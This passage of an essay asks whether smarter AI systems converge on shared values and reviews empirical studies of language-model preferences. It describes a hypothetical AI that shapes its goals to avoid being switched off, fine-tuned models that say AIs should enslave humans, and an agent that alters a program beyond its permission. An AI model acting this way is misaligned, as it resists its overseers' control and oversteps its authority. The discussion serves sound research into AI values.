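The same is true of the weight they would give to human welfare. Miller and colleagues begin with a story about a paperclip maker of roughly human intelligence. It fears that its programmers will switch it off, so it commits to giving a third of the weight in its goals to their welfare and another third to humanity's. It keeps this commitment when it becomes far more powerful than they are. Later it meets thousands of rivals from other civilizations, and competition forces it to give up most of its old concerns. The rivals adopt a little of everyone's goals, so nearly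 all of them end up caring slightly about humans. They also care slightly about paperclips, and the resources they use to make them could have given trillions of people long and happy lives.

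## What language models show about convergence and consistency

Researchers cannot yet observe superintelligences, but they can question today's language models. If greater intelligence leads different minds to the same values, more capable models should contradict themselves less and agree with each other more. Most published tests used models from 2024 and 2025, which are weaker than the best systems of late 2026.

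### Fitting a utility function to choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known test, on 23 models of about GPT-4o's generation. They wrote 500 short descriptions of events, including "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%." They showed a model two events at a time and asked which it would prefer, with only "A" or "B" allowed as an answer. A model may favour whichever option comes first, so they also swapped the order and counted how often it chose each event. The 500 events make 124,750 pairs, so a program picked the comparisons likely to be most informative.

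They then looked for utilities that would explain the choices. They assumed that an event's utility varies a little from one question to the next, around an average $\mu$ with a variance $\sigma^2$. The probability that a model chooses $x$ over $y$ is then

$$\Phi(d), \quad \text{where } d = \frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}$$

Here $\Phi$ turns a number into a probability: 0 becomes 50%, 1 becomes 84% and 2 becomes 98%. Suppose a kayak has an average utility of 1, a horse 0 and a parrot −1, each with a variance of ½. The model should choose the kayak over the horse 84% of the time, the horse over the parrot 84% of the time, and the kayak over the parrot 98% of the time. A program adjusts the averages and variances until the predictions match the recorded choices as well as possible. The researchers then test the predictions on comparisons that were left out of the fitting.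 If a model's preferences were mostly circular, no set of averages would predict them well.

The predictions were more accurate for models that scored higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Circular preferences were also rarer in these models, and the largest models showed them in fewer than 1% of the sampled groups of three events. A model that chose at random would show them in a quarter of such groups, because two of the eight possible results of three comparisons are circular.

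*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the test on newer models and got similar figures. It fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, including GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, in four areas (religions, animals, countries and policies). The utilities predicted 94.4% of new choices on average, and never less than 88.9%. The smallest named model, Qwen3.5-9B, scored 93.6%, compared with 95.6% for its relative Qwen3.6-Plus, so most of the gain in consistency may come well before a model reaches the frontier.

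These results support coherence, but they are not evidence for or against simplicity. The method gives each of the 500 events its own average and variance, a thousand numbers in all, so it would work as well for a long list of unrelated tastes as for a single principle.

### Doubts about the method

A forced choice can make preferences look more complete than they are. The woman who has no preference between a Fabergé egg and her wedding album would still have to answer "A" or "B". *Mind the Gap* (2026) therefore adds two answers, "Equal" and "Depends", to a set of moral dilemmas for AI systems, and counts how often a model uses them. Mazeika and colleagues gave the smaller models no option for "no preference", yet took the growing decisiveness of larger models as a sign that their preferences were becoming complete.

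A model may also have different utilities in different settings. Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o's hardly changed when they translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors or placed the questions after pages of software code. But *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), whose tests included Claude Sonnet 4.6, found that models rank countries differently depending on the deployment context. The most widely alarming result in *Utility Engineering* also concerned countries. GPT-4o's fitted utilities implied that it would give up about ten American lives to save one Japanese life. If a model's ranking of countries changes from one job to the next, that ranking is a poor candidate for a final goal.

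A high overall score can also hide particular contradictions. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) changes one outcome in graded steps and compares each step with the same alternative. For example, a model that would rather save ten people than a famous painting should also prefer saving a hundred people to saving the painting. A list of utilities could predict 94% of a model's choices even if many of the other 6% failed this kind of test. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found a similar mixture in choices between investments. The models showed a recognizable attitude to risk, but economically irrelevant features of the question sometimes affected their choices.

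It's also unclear how much the utilities explain outside the questionnaire. Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire at the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum in Boston. The largest models named the painting (or other option) with the highest fitted utility just over 60% of the time. That is far better than chance when there are many options, but the answers still only show what a model says it would save. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* tested behaviour and reports that a model can consistently choose an outcome on a questionnaire without that outcome serving as an incentive.

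### Are abler models more alike?

To compare models with each other, Mazeika and colleagues treated each model's utilities as a long list of numbers and calculated the cosine similarity of every pair of lists:

$$\text{similarity}(u,v) = \frac{\sum_i u_i v_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i u_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i v_i^2}}$$

Suppose one model gives three events utilities of 1, 0 and −1, and another gives them 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The cosine similarity of these two lists has a numerator of 1 + 0 + 0.5 = 1.5 and a denominator of about 1.73, so it is about 0.87. Lists in the same proportions score 1, opposite lists score −1, and unrelated lists tend to score near 0. The scores rose substantially with capability, even between models from different companies. The researchers suspect the main cause is pre-training data, the enormous and overlapping collections of text from which models first learn.

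Part of the rise may come from better measurement. If small models often answer at random, their fitted utilities will contain a lot of noise, which lowers the measured correlation between models. Suppose two models' true values have a correlation of 0.8. If questioning either model twice gives utilities that correlate at only 0.5, the measured correlation between the two models will be about 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. If questioning twice gives utilities that correlate at 0.95, the measured correlation will be about 0.76, nearly double, even though the models' true values are the same.

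Some of the agreement is also about what is useful. The 500 events include receiving $10 and receiving $500,000, and almost any agent with a use for money would prefer the second. A model that confuses the two amounts will disagree with more capable models that don't. This kind of agreement is Bostrom's instrumental convergence, and it would appear even if the models' final goals had nothing in common.

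Mazeika and colleagues also found signs that more capable models were becoming more like people than like ideal reasoners. They asked models to choose between $1,000 now and various sums after one to sixty months. As capability rose, the answers fitted a hyperbolic curve better and an exponential one worse. People's answers tend to be hyperbolic too, which can make their choices inconsistent over time. Suppose an agent divides every sum by one plus the number of months it has to wait. It takes $1,000 now over $1,500 in a month, because it values the larger sum at $750. But it values $1,000 in twelve months at about $77 and $1,500 in thirteen months at about $107, so it plans to wait for the larger sum. When the twelve months are up, it will take the $1,000 instead. An exponential discounter never reverses its choice in this way. If capability alone were making models more alike, we might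 expect them to lose such human inconsistencies, whereas a model that learns from human writing should pick them up.

Takemoto's results also suggest movement towards people. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, used the Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories about whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. He tested 75 versions of models such as GPT, Claude, Llama and DeepSeek, nearly all released in 2024 and 2025. For each of nine factors, such as whether the people in danger are young or old, he calculated how much it changed a model's probability of sparing someone. This gave each model nine numbers, and he measured their distance $D$ from the corresponding human averages. For a model with $S$ parameters, he found

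$$D \propto S^{-0.10}$$

A tenfold increase in parameters reduces the distance between models and people by about 21% (a factor of 10⁻⁰·¹), and a thousandfold increase only halves it. Extended reasoning also brought models, especially small ones, closer to people.

Two models that are both near the human average can't be far from each other, so this is evidence of convergence. Takemoto also noticed that large models were less scattered around the trend than small ones, though he judged this by looking at the graph. He suggests that large models may be approaching a common moral outlook that reflects all the people whose writing they learned from, or may just be answering more consistently. Greater consistency could also explain much of why large models are closer to the human average, because random choices give every factor a weight near zero, and people's choices don't.

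It would be odd for pure reason to lead to the human average, which blends the conflicting opinions of many people, mostly from Western countries. If a different public had played the game, the average would have been different, but the models would presumably reason about car crashes just as well.

### Tests in which size matters less

Models converge less on dilemmas without an obvious answer. In *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested more than twenty models on AIRiskDilemmas, a set of 3,000 dilemmas. In one, an AI system discovers that another AI has faked some of its results, but exposing it would stop clinical trials that are helping dying patients. The researchers linked each option to values such as truthfulness or care, and counted each choice as a win for the values linked to the chosen option. They then ranked 16 values with Elo ratings,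 the system that ranks chess players by their wins and losses.

Within most families, models of different sizes ranked values similarly. This was true of Llama 3.1, compared at 8 billion and 405 billion parameters, and of the GPT-4.1, Claude, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Mixtral families. Giving o3-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet or DeepSeek R1 more time to reason made little difference. But leading models from different companies differed sharply in how they ranked care. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3 ranked it in their top three, while GPT-4.1 ranked it 10th and Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked it 11th. In a dilemma about a student whose essay hints at trouble at home, Gemini and DeepSeek reported the concern, while GPT-4.1 and Claude only marked the essay.

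These comparisons come close to a natural experiment on whether priorities depend on training or capability. Models in one family usually have similar training and similar priorities, even though their capabilities differ. Leading models from different companies are similarly capable, but their training and priorities differ. The exceptions also fit the view that priorities depend on training. In the Llama 4, Gemma 3 and Ministral families, models of different sizes had different priorities, and the researchers suspect that the companies trained them differently. Gemma 3 12B resembled the older Gemma 2 27B, perhaps because Google trained it to imitate the older model.

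All the leading models ranked privacy first or second. Chiu and colleagues link this to privacy laws and to the values AI companies say they want their models to have.

Larger models may also have more pronounced values. *Value Portrait* (Han, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked 44 models of the GPT-4o and o3-mini generation to rate how closely 520 answers to everyday questions matched their own thoughts. It then scored the models on ten values, using data on how people with different values rated the same answers. In each family, small models scored about the same on all ten values, while larger ones scored clearly higher on some than on others. Random ratings, or ratings near the middle of the scale, could explain the small models' even scores. Even so, the pattern is the opposite of what we would expect if greater intelligence made values simpler.

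Han and colleagues also found that most models shared a broad pattern, with high scores for benevolence, security and self-direction and low scores for power, achievement and tradition. They think this comes from the training that makes models follow instructions and avoid harm. Sharper profiles don't conflict with convergence, since different models can have the same sharp profile.

But the pattern depends on the test. In *Growth First, Care Second?*, Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026) presented GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Gemini-2.5-Flash with 5,728 real dilemmas from Reddit, such as whether to move to a city or stay in a small town. All three models favoured exploration and growth over benevolence and connection. They agreed with each other here too, but benevolence had come near the top in *Value Portrait*. The two projects define benevolence differently, and *Value Portrait* had models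 rate sentences, while *Growth First, Care Second?* had them give advice. Chiu and colleagues found a still larger gap between the values models state and the choices they make. When they asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet directly which values mattered more, both models put privacy 14th out of 16, but put it first when they had to choose what to do.

The values a language model expresses can depend on the length of its answer. In *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, Nair and Wang (2025) asked small models from five families, including Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, to decide everyday dilemmas. They inferred the models' values once from short decisions and once from the order in which the models gave 5, 10 or 20 arguments. The two sets of values were only weakly correlated. Further training to make the models helpful and safe modestly improved the match. Larger models may be more consistent,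 but if one model's values change this much with the length of its answer, a comparison between two models may mostly reflect the kind of answer the researchers asked for.

### Do errors become less systematic?

A model can have consistent preferences and still pursue them badly. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether the mistakes of capable models look like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal or like confusion. They split error into two parts:

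$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Suppose two machines have to cut planks exactly one metre long. The first cuts every plank 4 millimetres too long, so its average squared error is 16, all of it bias. The second cuts four planks, with errors of 10, −2, 8 and 0 millimetres. Its planks are also 4 millimetres too long on average, but its average squared error is 42, of which 16 is bias and 26 is variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share that comes from variance *error-incoherence*. It is 0 for the first machine and 26/42, or about 62%, for the second.

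The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually repeating each at least 30 times. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their errors that came from variance. Harder questions take longer, but that doesn't explain the whole effect. When the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the *same* question, variance accounted for a much larger share of the errors in the longer ones, although they were about as accurate.

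Model size had mixed effects. On easy questions, larger Qwen3 models had less error-incoherence than smaller ones. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though the researchers call that trend noisy. They also trained small networks of various sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger networks reduced their bias faster than their variance, so they learned the right target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

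These results weaken the expectation that a more intelligent system will automatically act with a single purpose. But they concern variance as a share of total error, and that share can rise even as variance itself falls. If a small model has a total error of 10, of which 6 is variance, and a large one has a total of 2, of which 1.6 is variance, error-incoherence rises from 60% to 80%, although the large model is both less erratic and more accurate. Averaging can also reduce variance. With o4-mini, the average of E attempts had about 1/E of the variance of a single attempt. An agent that could average its attempts in this way might pursue a goal much more steadily than these models did, although it can't average over actions that it can't undo.

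The tests also needed a right answer to measure errors against. A chess player who wants only to win may still blunder at random, so random mistakes don't show that a system lacks a final goal. Hägele and colleagues point out that if trainers reward the wrong thing, the resulting bias could come to dominate as models improve. They believe none of their tasks involved a reward that was wrong in an important way.

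### Why similar models are weak evidence about intelligence

The best argument that convergence goes deeper than shared habits is based on how networks represent the world. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the *Platonic representation hypothesis*, which holds that as neural networks improve, they represent things in increasingly similar ways because they all learn from one underlying reality. The name refers to Plato's prisoners, who see only shadows on the wall of a cave. In this analogy, a photograph of a dog on a beach and the sentence "a dog on a beach" would both be shadows of the same scene.

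Huh and colleagues tested this by comparing which items each network represents as close together. If a vision network represents the dog photograph as close to a wolf photograph, a language model might also place their captions close together. They found that language models that predicted text better also matched vision networks more closely. But the match was still low, reaching about 0.16 on a scale where 1 means that the two networks always have the same nearest neighbours. The researchers left open how much of the gap was noise.

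If the hypothesis is right, superintelligences could end up with similar ontologies, which would remove one reason for their goals to differ. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that evaluations may converge in the same way as descriptions. But the dog exists whatever anyone thinks of it, and it causes both the photograph and the caption. Unless some moral claims are also true independently of what people think, the common cause of two models' values is what people have written about right and wrong. A model can also accurately represent the fact that people condemn cruelty without being any less likely to act cruelly.

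Agreement among existing language models is weak evidence about intelligence as such, because the models are not independent of one another. They learn from many of the same books and websites. Companies then train them further with ratings from people, who follow instructions written by firms that all want a helpful product that won't embarrass them. Some models also learn from the answers of other models. And companies don't release systems that fail their own checks, so the models available for testing have already passed similar filters.

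Capability is also correlated with these causes. The models with the highest MMLU scores were usually trained on more text, and given more careful post-training, than those with the lowest. So a graph of similarity against capability can't separate the effect of intelligence from the effect of the training that produced it.

### Changing the training without changing the capability

One way to separate the effects of capability and training is to hold capability roughly steady and change the training. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered coding requests with insecure code and didn't mention the security flaws. The examples did not discuss ethics. But when the researchers asked the model unrelated questions, it sometimes said that AIs should enslave humans, or gave dangerous advice. It gave such answers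 about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions, while the original GPT-4o never did.

They also trained a model on the same flawed code, but in this version the user asked for it for a computer security class. That model did not become broadly malicious. So the broad malice came from what secretly handing over flawed code implied about the assistant, rather than from the code alone. A preference for simple functions might help explain why the malice spread beyond coding, since "be malicious" may be easier to learn than "be malicious only when writing code".

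This small amount of training can't have removed most of what GPT-4o knew, yet it changed the model's answers on subjects ranging from honesty to world domination. Betley and colleagues saw the strongest effects in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, which were among the more capable models they tried, so greater ability didn't obviously protect against them. Mazeika and colleagues made a model's values kinder by training it to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, which reduced its political bias even in situations the training hadn't covered. Evidently, intelligence at the level these models have reached doesn't prevent training from changing their values.

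Someone who expects convergence can answer that GPT-4o is not a superintelligence, and that a much better reasoner might notice its new malice and reject it. The experiment can't rule that out. It also doesn't prove that the model acquired a malicious final goal, since most of its answers were still harmless. The model may have learned from the many villains in human writing to play one some of the time. The result does support Taylor's suspicion that values aren't a separate component, because engineers who changed one narrow habit also changed much else.

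A failure in a company's own safety tests would be harder to interpret. Suppose a company shelved a far more capable model because it didn't reliably stay within the limits of its authority. If the company had tried to train it to respect those limits, the failure would be evidence that a system can be extremely capable without reliably doing what its makers want.

It would be much weaker evidence of what the model wanted, if the model wanted anything. Suppose an agent is told to repair one program and alters another that it had no permission to touch. It might value control for its own sake, or it might have wanted only to finish the repair and found the second program in the way. It might also have misread its orders, or made the kind of random mistake that Hägele and colleagues measured. To tell these explanations apart, testers would have to repeat the task many times and vary it. If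 the agent still altered programs without permission when doing so made the repair slower, the repair couldn't be its reason. One company's decision about one model also can't show whether different developers' systems are moving towards the same goals.

### An experiment that would help

A better test would vary both capability and training. Researchers could prepare two collections of text that contain the same facts but opposite values. The writers in one might admire loyalty to their own group, and those in the other impartial concern for strangers. The researchers would train a series of models from small to large on each collection, with no human ratings afterwards, and compare the models' values. They would question every model twice, correct for noise, and leave out questions such as whether $500,000 is better than $10.

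Two large models that learned from the same collection would probably agree, whatever the explanation. The informative comparison is between models that learned from different collections. These invented similarity scores show what each explanation predicts:

| Comparison | Small models | Large models |
|---|---|---|
| Same collection | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Different collections, if training sets the values | 0.1 | 0.1 |
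| Different collections, if intelligence sets the values | 0.1 | 0.8 |

If the scores in the last comparison rose, researchers would still have to find out what the models were converging on. Both series might move towards impartial concern, which would fit moral realism, or towards resources and survival, which would look more like instrumental convergence. Researchers could also ask the large models to reflect on their values at length and see whether this made the two series more or less alike.

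The hardest part would be getting the texts. Nobody has two libraries that agree on every fact but disagree about values, and a program that rewrote one library to make the other would probably leave traces of the original values in both. Training the largest models twice would also be very expensive. A cheaper version would take one finished model of each size and train its copies further to give them opposite values, as Betley and colleagues did with flawed code. But all the copies would share what the original had learned from human writing, so if the larger ones' values became more alike again, that shared learning could be the reason.
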